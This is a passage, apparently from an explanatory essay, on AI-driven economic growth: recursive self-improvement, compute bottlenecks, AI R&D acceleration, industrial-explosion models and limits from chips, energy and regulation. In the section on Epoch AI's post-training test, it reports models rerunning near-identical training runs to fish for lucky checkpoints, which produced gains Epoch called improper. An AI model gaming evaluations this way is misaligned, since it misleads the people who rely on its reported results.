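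Later theory has not settled the value of σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on experiments and adds other possible bottlenecks, including human labour and the computing power needed to run AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) addresses only the question of when AI can replace human thinking and explicitly excludes computing power for experiments.

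### Steady progress at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Google's new model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

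The weak-link view predicts this steady rate when machines speed up one task and the others stay slow. But the finding does not show which task is slow. It could be human supervision or waiting for experiments. AI may still have helped, because progress might have slowed without it if ideas are getting harder to find.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). Both accounts could be true if AI has made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, or if its contribution grew during the autumn. But the index is a better measure of any speed-up than a remark in an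 interview.

### Tests of research judgement

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models each tried to invent a better method of post-training, which refines a model after its main training. Each model had a fixed 3,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used to train AI. The benchmark was a recent method invented by humans, which neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

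OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after Epoch AI excluded improper gains and allowed for the method's slow training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found no useful improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

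Weak judgement clearly contributed to this failure, since the models spent part of their budget on runs they had identified as uninformative. Two newer models whose training data probably included the human method also fell short, so implementing a good idea was difficult too. But the test covers only one invention. To measure the role of computing power, Epoch AI would have to vary the budget and give human researchers the same 3,000 hours.

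Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors graded the results and rejected both. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the project's members recorded their predictions before the runs. A second model with different software failed in similar ways. Two questions are a small sample, and graders who already have an answer may be hard on a different one. Still, the result again suggests that judgement is the weak part, because the agents built and ran what they planned.

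The company Prime Intellect found that models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method. The differences suggest that a better researcher can get more out of an experiment, but they don't show how much more is possible.

The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that other assumptions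 changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

METR also included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The rapid trend therefore shows that AI is taking over more of the engineering. It is weak evidence about whether computing power limits research, because a model that finishes a week's programming in an hour may still have to wait for the same training run.

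### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

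METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If this is right, research work must have sped up much more than model progress has. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. If each supplied half of past progress and training runs keep growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms require both thinking and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement without more experiments takes nine times as much thinking.

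Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, estimates four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty. She raises this to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The next table extends the calculation to other values of σ, using equal weights and assuming that computing power for experiments stayed on its earlier path.

| Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Extra thinking needed if σ = 2.58 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 0.5 |
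|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times | 9 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 5.2 times | 7.8 times | Impossible |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 10.5 times | 23 times | Impossible |

A true speed-up of 1.9, if AI caused nearly all of it, would therefore be good evidence against a strict compute bottleneck, but a speed-up of 1.4 would not, because it is possible even if σ is 0.5. METR suggests that the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

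Independent evidence on how much faster people work with AI could narrow the range, but it is poor. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a twelvefold gain. METR (2025) describes a trial in which programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools made them faster. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

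Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A comment on an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa helps explain the figure. If engineers once spent half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, useful code can at most double. An eightfold increase means the other work has become faster too, or much of the extra code is worth little.

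The assessment also does not establish whether intelligence replaced computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing, but Anthropic may have given more chips to experiments or to running its AI researchers, in which case part of the speed-up came from a physical input. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the evidence most relevant to this question.

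### How fast the loop can turn

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Ord points out that such extrapolations can miss a limit he calls the generation time, which is the time it takes to go from one AI system to the improved system it helps build. Capability can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

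Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would fit into a year. If training and testing always take at least a month, only four fit into the first year, and twelve into each year after that. Better judgement could lower the minimum by making some tests unnecessary, but each new system would still need some serial time.

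Growth could still be very fast, as it could with delays in deploying discoveries. If each monthly generation doubled capability, capability would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Whether each generation could keep doubling it depends on σ, because the available chips limit how many experiments can be run in a month.

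## How fast factories, energy supply and chip production can grow

If a shortage of chips holds back AI research, progress depends partly on how fast companies can build chip factories. Those factories need machine tools, buildings and electricity, which other factories and power stations have to supply first. Under full automation, a shortage of workers would no longer slow any of this, and growth would depend on how quickly equipment could produce more equipment.

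### The Von Neumann growth rate

The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand by reproducing its own equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it, assuming that labour never runs short and that all output goes back into production.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and the machines never wear out. Each machine can either produce 20 tonnes of steel a year or build two new machines a year, each of which takes 10 tonnes of steel. With 100 machines, the economy grows fastest if 50 make steel and 50 build machines. The first 50 produce 1,000 tonnes of steel, which the other 50 turn into 100 new machines, so the economy doubles in a year.

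Making each new machine takes half a year of one machine's time in a workshop and another half-year in a steelworks. The growth rate is therefore 1/(0.5 + 0.5), or 100 per cent a year. If engineers made the workshops infinitely fast, growth would rise only to 1/0.5, or 200 per cent a year, because making the steel would still take half a year of machine time.

An economy that starts with the wrong mix of machines grows more slowly at first. With 90 machines fixed in steelworks and only 10 in workshops, it can add 20 machines in the first year. If all the new machines go into workshops, the economy has 120 machines after one year and 180 after two. The mix is then right, and in the third year the total doubles to 360.

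### Doubling in about a year

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder applies this method to the American economy. Binder trained as a physicist and is a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. He uses official 2017 tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment and buildings that industries own and how fast these wear out. In his calculation, robots and computers replace every worker, but each industry keeps its 2017 production methods.

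If labour were free, the economy could double in 1.1 years without running its equipment any harder than today. Paying for the robots and computers raises this to 1.2 years. Binder assumes a humanoid robot's body costs $30,000 in mass production. Working around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, it would earn that back in about six weeks. He also assumes, as Erdil and Besiroglu did, that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second. A server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could then do the work of about 130 people. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing power, the economy takes 2.1 years to double.

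Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude, so that pessimistic case does not cover the whole range. If AI needed a hundred times the central figure, one server would replace only 1.3 workers. By Binder's figures, renting it would cost about $140,000 a year, while the workers would cost $91,000, so firms would have little reason to automate. Binder, commenting as djbinder, accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but he expects such costs to fall quickly.

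He then adds further obstacles one at a time. These are the resulting doubling times in months:

| Included so far | Equipment used as much as now | Round the clock, with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel twice as capital-intensive | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Time to build and install equipment | 18 | 14 | 9 |
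| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to grow at a rate somewhere between those in the last two columns. Even the slowest case, a doubling time of 36 months, means growth of about 26 per cent a year, not far below the usual threshold for explosive growth. With free labour, the same method gives doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years for other rich countries, excluding two with unreliable data.

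These rates are much higher than the roughly 6 per cent an economy could achieve by reinvesting a fifth of its output in today's mix of capital. In every row but the last, Binder's economy reinvests everything, and it builds hardly any houses, shops or hospitals. Construction's share of output rises fourfold and machinery's sixteenfold. He measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much. Human services could become very expensive in such an economy, as Baumol's argument predicts, while the number of factories kept doubling.

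### Ore, oil and building time

Mining gets harder as companies use up the richest deposits. Copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today, so miners must process roughly four times as much rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Mining is such a small part of the economy that this would barely slow growth.

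Copper could become a more serious problem later. In rock containing less than about 0.1 per cent copper, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary minerals instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them could take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy. Miners would be close to using rock that poor once the economy had grown tenfold. Manufacturers could then switch to aluminium for most wiring, though motors and transformers would have to be somewhat larger.

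Oil would run short much sooner. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock with current methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels that remain, so oil could not support an economy five times today's size. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

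Giving up fossil fuels would slow growth considerably. An economy running on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would double in about 18 months at the prices forecast for 2030, compared with 11 months on fossil fuels. The 18-month figure is probably too optimistic, because four hours of storage would not keep factories running through a winter night. Nuclear power avoids the storage problem and would allow the economy to double in about 17 months.

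Equipment also produces nothing until someone has installed it. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the effect with a simple formula. If an economy could grow at a continuous rate *a* with no delay, and each investment takes *τ* years to start working, its growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a*e^(−*gτ*)

With an *a* of 0.8 a year and no delay, the economy doubles in ten months. With a one-year delay, it takes 17 months. If better machines then double *a*, the doubling time falls only to 11 months, and even a tenfold increase from 0.8 cuts it only to five months. Serial time in construction therefore reduces the benefit of every other improvement, and more so as growth gets faster.

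Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, although most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay between their arrival and the factory's completion is about half the building time. Binder assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Even with delays of two years for structures and six months for equipment, the economy would double in about 18 months.

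### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy resembles the example with too many steelworks, because it makes many consumer goods and relatively few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to change the mix while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start from a low level. Energy supply takes longest, with a first doubling in four to five years and a second in a little over two, assuming realistic construction times. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

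Investors could start this process without redirecting the whole economy. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13 per cent of GDP in an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes doubles total output in about five years. With only 0.1 per cent, output still doubles in about twelve years, because most of the sector's growth comes from reinvesting what it makes.

In the main calculation, a planner foresees every shortage and never builds the wrong factory. On the fastest path, investment passes 60 per cent of output by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth, compared with about 18 per cent of GDP for private investment in the United States now. Binder finds that rapid growth does not require such extreme saving. Even if people consumed 80 per cent of output, energy production would double in under six years, not counting construction time. Real investors would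 probably take longer because they lack the planner's perfect foresight, and saving more would not make up for that.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reach a similar result by dividing the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories using present technology copy themselves about once a year. In the third, microscopic machines copy themselves in days or weeks. The agreement with Binder on the second stage is modest support, since both estimates depend on cheap and capable robots. The first-stage estimate is more surprising because it needs no robots. A tenfold increase is far more than the 19 per cent that Jones and Tonetti expect from unlimited cognitive work, and it requires AI's instructions to make manual workers much more productive.

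A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculation starts when robots can do all the work and cannot be used to predict when that will happen.

Binder defends that starting point in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that good control is what robots lack. Technicians have handled radioactive material with remote arms since the 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines. He adds that if one task in 20 still needed people, displaced workers could take it over and output could grow 20-fold, much as in Erdil and Besiroglu's one-off jump. That is correct only if those workers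 can learn the remaining task, and output would reach its limit much earlier if the task depended on a few thousand specialists.

### One scarce machine

An industry-wide average can hide a single input that is hard to expand. Chipmakers print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that ASML would be the main constraint on the growth of AI computing by 2030. According to LongPort, he expects ASML's output to rise from about 70 machines a year to 80 next year and barely 100 by 2030, because the suppliers of its lenses and light sources cannot expand quickly. At that growth rate, about 9 per cent a year, output would take eight years to double.

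Binder's data cannot rule this problem out. His tables cover 398 industries, but his figures for equipment needs cover only about 70 broader groups, so each industry is assigned its group's average. Commenting as djbinder, he argues that chips make up a small part of all equipment and that industry can compensate for long lead times by starting more production. But he also says he has not studied chips in detail and may have missed a bottleneck hidden within a larger sector.

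A rough calculation supports him for the first few years. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumed that it takes three and a half EUV machines to supply the chips for a gigawatt of AI data centres. By Binder's central estimate, a gigawatt of servers could do the work of about 11 million people. The 70 machines that ASML makes in a year could therefore provide chips to replace more than 200 million workers, if they made nothing else. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing power to do the same work, though, the figure would be about 2 million. An economy that doubled every year would also eventually outgrow a supply of EUV machines that rose by only 9 per cent a year.

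ASML might expand much faster if customers paid it to. Patel puts the cost of three and a half machines at about $1.2 billion and a gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion, so a buyer could pay several times the current price for the machines without greatly raising the total. But more money would not immediately produce people who know how to make the lenses. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* lists lead times of 12 to 18 months and the limits of specialised suppliers among the obstacles that would remain even if AI did all the engineering. Its argument is about AI without humanoid robots, so it gives good reason to doubt that AI confined to computers could multiply chip production, but weaker reason to doubt that robot workers could.

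Superhuman ability might help more with chip production than with most other inputs. A superintelligence might invent a simpler way to print chips, or software that needs fewer of them. Expert-level AI would have the same incentive to look for these, but it might not find them, since human experts have already worked on both problems for decades with enormous budgets.

### How fast supply is growing now

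Chip sales reached $298.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 79 per cent on a year earlier, according to Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing* (2026). Most of that growth came from higher prices. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* calculates that the market is growing by only 11 per cent in constant dollars, and reports low growth in sales of chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. The 11 per cent may understate the growth in computing power, since newer chips do more calculations. Still, spending on chips has so far grown much faster than production.

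Energy supply is growing slowly too. The world's electricity use has recently risen by 3 to 4 per cent a year, which would double it in about twenty years. Solar capacity has grown much faster, doubling roughly every three years. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US power project completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier. Buyers of large transformers often wait two years or more.

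Binder leaves backlogs for turbines and transformers out of his growth rates because he counts them as queues, not construction time. This is reasonable in the long run, because a queue shortens once manufacturers build more factories. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains how customers could bring this about by paying more. Turbine makers together invest about $5 billion a year. If AI companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generating capacity, the extra $100 billion would cover twenty years of that investment. Power is only about 7 per cent of a data centre's cost, so AI companies could afford the higher price. But the queues have lasted through several years of strong demand, which suggests that manufacturers respond much more slowly than Binder's planner would.

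Robots are furthest from the pace he describes. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 540,000 new industrial robots in factories worldwide in 2024, slightly fewer than in 2022. Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. Today's low numbers are weak evidence about whether they could, because few companies want robots that can do only a small part of a worker's job.

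### Old methods and new designs

The growth rates in Binder's first calculation require no new technology beyond the AI and robots. In the third part, he goes further and asks what an automated economy could do with methods people already know or once used. The last row below, by contrast, relies on new designs and covers only the energy supply.

| Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods, with a separate construction time for each industry | 12 months |
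| No offices, payroll departments or other support for human workers | 9.5 months |
| Also better management, cheaper short-lived equipment, and more robots in place of specialised machines | About 6 months |
| Methods from 1947 to 2017 with similar changes | About 5 months |
| New solar designs (energy supply only) | 9 to 23 days |

Methods from 1947 help because factories then used more workers and less equipment per unit of output. Engineers have since replaced workers with expensive machines, which makes sense when wages are high but not when robots are cheap. Binder's central range is four to eight months, though he considers several of the adjustments uncertain. Expert-level AI could probably make most of these savings, since the methods are on record and the simplifications are obvious once no people work in the building.

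In the fourth part, Binder considers what better designs could add, starting with energy because it limits growth most. In a fully electric economy with today's solar panels, the power industry would need about 1.6 years to produce enough energy to replace itself. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* raised this payback time as an objection to very fast growth. Another replied that no law of physics requires it to be that long, since plants such as duckweed can double in a day or two.

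Binder proposes a thin plastic solar film that robots unroll on the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and needs to last only a year, because most equipment in a fast-growing economy is new. Batteries made largely of iron ore store power overnight. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. After allowing for the factories and for delays, he calculates that the energy supply could double every 16 days. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

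The rest of the economy might not keep up. If energy were free and other methods stayed the same, the economy's doubling time would fall only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks robots and chips might limit growth more than energy does, and says their long supply chains are harder to analyse. His 16-day figure is therefore a limit on growth, not a forecast for the economy.

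A reader of the third part suggested also speeding up factories by making everything in them five times smaller. Many industrial processes would then run about five times as fast, and he estimated that a miniature economy could double in five weeks before building full-sized goods. He acknowledged that ovens and electric motors would not speed up.

Superintelligence would probably contribute most to designs of this kind. An economy has to double 6.6 times to grow 100-fold, which takes about six and a half years if each doubling takes a year, under three years if each takes five months, and about seven months if each takes one month. Better designs could therefore save between two and six years, on top of any time superintelligence saved in developing the robots.

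### Limits that no design removes

The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum amount of energy for making a material from what is in the ground and the air. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, so no intelligence could make iron from ore with a tenth of the energy these plants use. But it could design products that need less metal, which is how Binder's solar film saves most of its energy. Some steps also take a fixed time. Concrete has to harden, and a solar field finished at sunset produces no power until morning.

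Some materials would run short as well. Binder's solar design would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine once it supplied about 100 terawatts, compared with the 18 terawatts people use now. Seawater contains far more iodine, and other designs might not need caesium. Land is harder to replace, and panels covering all of it would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or about 330 times current use. An economy would reach that level after only eight or nine doublings.

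Nuclear power needs much less land, but its heat would warm the Earth. A thousand terawatts of heat, spread over the Earth's surface, is about 2 watts per square metre, roughly half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Growth beyond that would require getting more from each unit of energy or moving industry into space.

Expert-level AI with good robots would run into the same limits as superintelligence. If energy use doubled every year, solar panels would cover all the land in under nine years, or in under nine months if it doubled every month. People would stop adding panels long before then, since they need the land for other things.

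## Regulation, adoption and demand as limits

People would refuse to cover most of their land with solar panels long before they reached a physical limit. They also oppose data centres near their homes, ask to see a human doctor and take years to change how an office works. Because these limits depend on what people decide, people can lift the ones that turn out to be mistakes and keep the ones that protect something they value.

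### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Much of Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth concerns such limits. They say that better AI can easily produce explosive growth in a textbook model, but that the result depends on five conditions, and they doubt that all will hold. Machines have to take over work quickly across the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting their money to human services or scarce physical goods. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it. Cyberattacks that use AI must not destroy much of the gain. AI also has to automate research so thoroughly that technology advances explosively.

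The condition about research may not be necessary. In the models of full automation, growth can pass 10 per cent without new inventions if the machines are cheap enough. The conditions about spending and buyers are harder to drop, because no improvement in AI guarantees that they will be met.

Moll and Imas also point out that a slow start makes any growth target harder to reach. If growth stays at 2 per cent for the first five years, doubling income within fifteen years requires growth of 6.1 per cent a year over the remaining ten, which is above their baseline of 4 to 5 per cent. A tenfold increase requires almost 25 per cent a year.

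In August 2026, Moll bet on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays $40,000 to a charity if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year at any time before the end of 2033. Otherwise the philosopher William MacAskill pays him $10,000. Measuring from the peak means a rebound after a recession doesn't count. Three other people made similar bets at the same odds, bringing the total stakes to $60,000 on explosive growth and $240,000 against it.

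At these odds, the two sides break even if the chance of explosive growth is 20 per cent. The bet therefore suggests that Moll thinks the chance is lower than that, which is a weaker claim than "extremely unlikely". He would still win the bet if growth reached 12 per cent in a year, even though that would count heavily against his forecast with Imas.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Moll and Imas note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its most extreme scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents the model, which calculates the path of the economy up to 2030 from assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The economist Diane Coyle (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, quotes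 the growth rates in the first row of this table. The last row shows how large the economy would become if each rate continued for fifteen years.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth reached by 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP in 2030 compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Size of the economy after fifteen years at that rate | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 8.6 times |

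Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the median answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario.

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The gain of 32 per cent is larger than the 19 per cent that Jones and Tonetti expect from unlimited cognitive work, partly because σ is 0.5 here instead of 0.3. But the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so growth would presumably slow once AI had spread through office work, and the 8.6-fold increase in the last row would never happen.

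The extreme scenario could come about without superintelligence if AI matched good professionals at half of their tasks and firms adopted it fast enough. AI's effect on research, where superhuman ability might matter most, raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent in all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

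### Slow adoption inside firms

So far, the gains inside firms have mostly been small. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reports in its *Annual Economic Report* of June 2026 that studies of single tasks often find that AI saves 20 to 50 per cent of the time, but estimates of its effect on productivity growth across the economy tend to be below 1 per cent. The BIS attributes the difference to the difficulty of adopting AI widely and fitting it into production. It also reports that American industries more exposed to AI have had faster productivity growth and slower job growth than others, so AI is having some effect.

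Firms have been slow to automate before. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago said that by 1920 companies had the technology to replace telephone operators but took about twenty years to do it.

Slow adoption lowers the economy's growth rate but not its eventual size. Suppose AI doubles the output of every firm that reorganises around it. The economy grows by an average of 15 per cent a year if all firms do this within five years, and by 3.5 per cent if they take twenty. If superintelligence instead quadruples each firm's output and firms again take twenty years, growth averages 7.2 per cent. That is about half the rate the less capable AI achieves with quick adoption, but the economy ends up twice as large. The speed of adoption therefore matters most for growth in the 2030s, while the quality of the AI matters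 more for how rich people are in 2080.

The slowest changes may also be the most valuable. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) contrasts a shop that adds a chatbot to its website with a market in which each customer's AI agent negotiates with the agents of many sellers. Rebuilding a market this way brings the largest gains but is expensive. Established firms can afford it but have little reason to disrupt their own business, while new firms have the motive but less money.

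*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, suggests that the economy does not lack ideas. Teresa Fort and colleagues studied more than four decades of data on American firms and found that a dollar of research produces at least as many ideas as it used to, and that ideas help a firm grow about as much as before. They attribute the slowdown in growth to trends that affect all firms alike. Their results contradict the finding by Bloom and colleagues that ideas are getting harder to find, on which many growth models rely.

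Fort and colleagues did not investigate what those trends are. The essay suggests that knowledge now spreads more slowly from the best firms to the rest, that a slower-growing workforce produces fewer start-ups, and that large firms use political connections to hold back competitors. If so, superhuman ideas would spread as slowly as ordinary ones. The study doesn't prove that new ideas raise total output as much as they once did, because a firm can also grow by taking customers from a rival.

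Better AI could make some of these delays worse. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that AI can relieve a bottleneck at one stage of innovation while worsening one at another, and that some constraints come from lasting features of human thought and social life. For instance, a company that receives a thousand good product ideas a week still needs managers to choose among them and customers willing to try something new.

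### Local opposition, licences and liability

Public opposition can also limit AI. In the United States, local opponents have blocked or delayed some data centre projects, complaining about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

Local opposition affects where companies build more than whether they build, because developers can try another county or country. It would slow AI much more if it led to national laws. It also shows that people may resist a technology because of its side effects, whatever they think of the product.

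The law also protects many professions. Imas told Patel that people hire a lawyer partly so that somebody stands behind the work, and that licensing rules will keep people in some jobs however well machines can do them. Even an AI that never made a mistake could not argue a case in court if the law allowed only licensed people to do so.

Better performance does reduce liability. Suppose one AI-written contract in 10,000 contains an error that costs $1 million. An insurer would have to charge at least $100 per contract. If a more capable AI made such errors in one contract in a million, the charge could fall to $1. That would save $99 per contract, but if a lawyer charges $1,000 for the same contract, the less reliable AI is already much cheaper.

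Philip Trammell, who took part in the same interview, expects such rules to be temporary. He argued that people have changed their minds many times about what only a human may do, and that political systems run by AI will probably out-compete the others once they are much more efficient. His argument is about which institutions survive in the long run, and he gave no date, so licensing rules could still slow growth for decades even if he is right.

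### Services that people want from people

Some buyers value goods and services more because a person took part, regardless of rules or what machines can do. Imas calls these goods and services the "relational sector". In an experiment, he and his colleagues asked people how much of their own money they would pay for an art print. When only one copy existed, people offered much more for a print by a human artist than for one made by AI. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print, apparently because it no longer connected them with the artist. Their offers for the AI print did not change with the number of copies.

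Few jobs consist entirely of work that people want a human to do. Suppose a doctor spends an hour on each patient, including ten minutes explaining the diagnosis and offering support, which patients want a person to do. If AI does everything else, the doctor can see six times as many patients. Expert-level AI might be enough to achieve this. Superintelligence might diagnose more accurately, but it could not raise the number of patients any further.

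Coyle expects economic value to shift towards human relationships as machine-made output becomes almost free. She points out that electricity generation now makes up only about 2 per cent of the British economy and printing 0.5 per cent, although modern life depends on both. She thinks AI will also become essential and cheap, and that other things will drive growth.

Trammell's central prediction is the opposite. He suggested that a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have expected people to spend nearly all their money on singers once they had all the horses, yurts and yoghurt they wanted. Instead, people invented so many new things to buy that singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Fully automated goods that don't exist yet, such as drugs that keep people healthy for longer, could absorb spending in the same way.

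The evidence does not yet show whether Trammell or Coyle is right. One experiment with art prints is weak evidence about doctors or teachers, and Imas himself says that economists lack data on how much more people would pay to keep a human involved. Superintelligence would matter more if Trammell is right, because it might invent far more goods that people want than expert-level AI would. If Coyle is right, much of the economy will consist of services whose value depends on human involvement. Growth would then be slower, but people who prefer a human teacher would not be worse off for having one.

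### Who buys the output

Automation could also hold back growth by reducing the number of customers. Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the BIS, argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (BIS, October 2026) that very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment. Companies that develop AI might then earn too little from a shrinking consumer market to continue.

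Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people consume 80 and firms invest 20. Automation then doubles output to 200. If firms invest 40 per cent of it, people consume 120, and an inventor who sells to consumers has a larger market than before. If firms invest 70 per cent, people consume only 60, and the inventor's market is smaller than before even though output has doubled.

The investment share rises because workers spend most of what they earn, while the owners of capital put much of their income into more AI. The BIS's annual report models an economy with both groups. In one of its four scenarios, firms see that their future market is shrinking and stop paying to automate further tasks. Growth first rises and then falls below its historical rate of 2 per cent a year, although the technology for faster growth exists. In the other three scenarios, growth continues as usual,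 rises by a constant amount or explodes.

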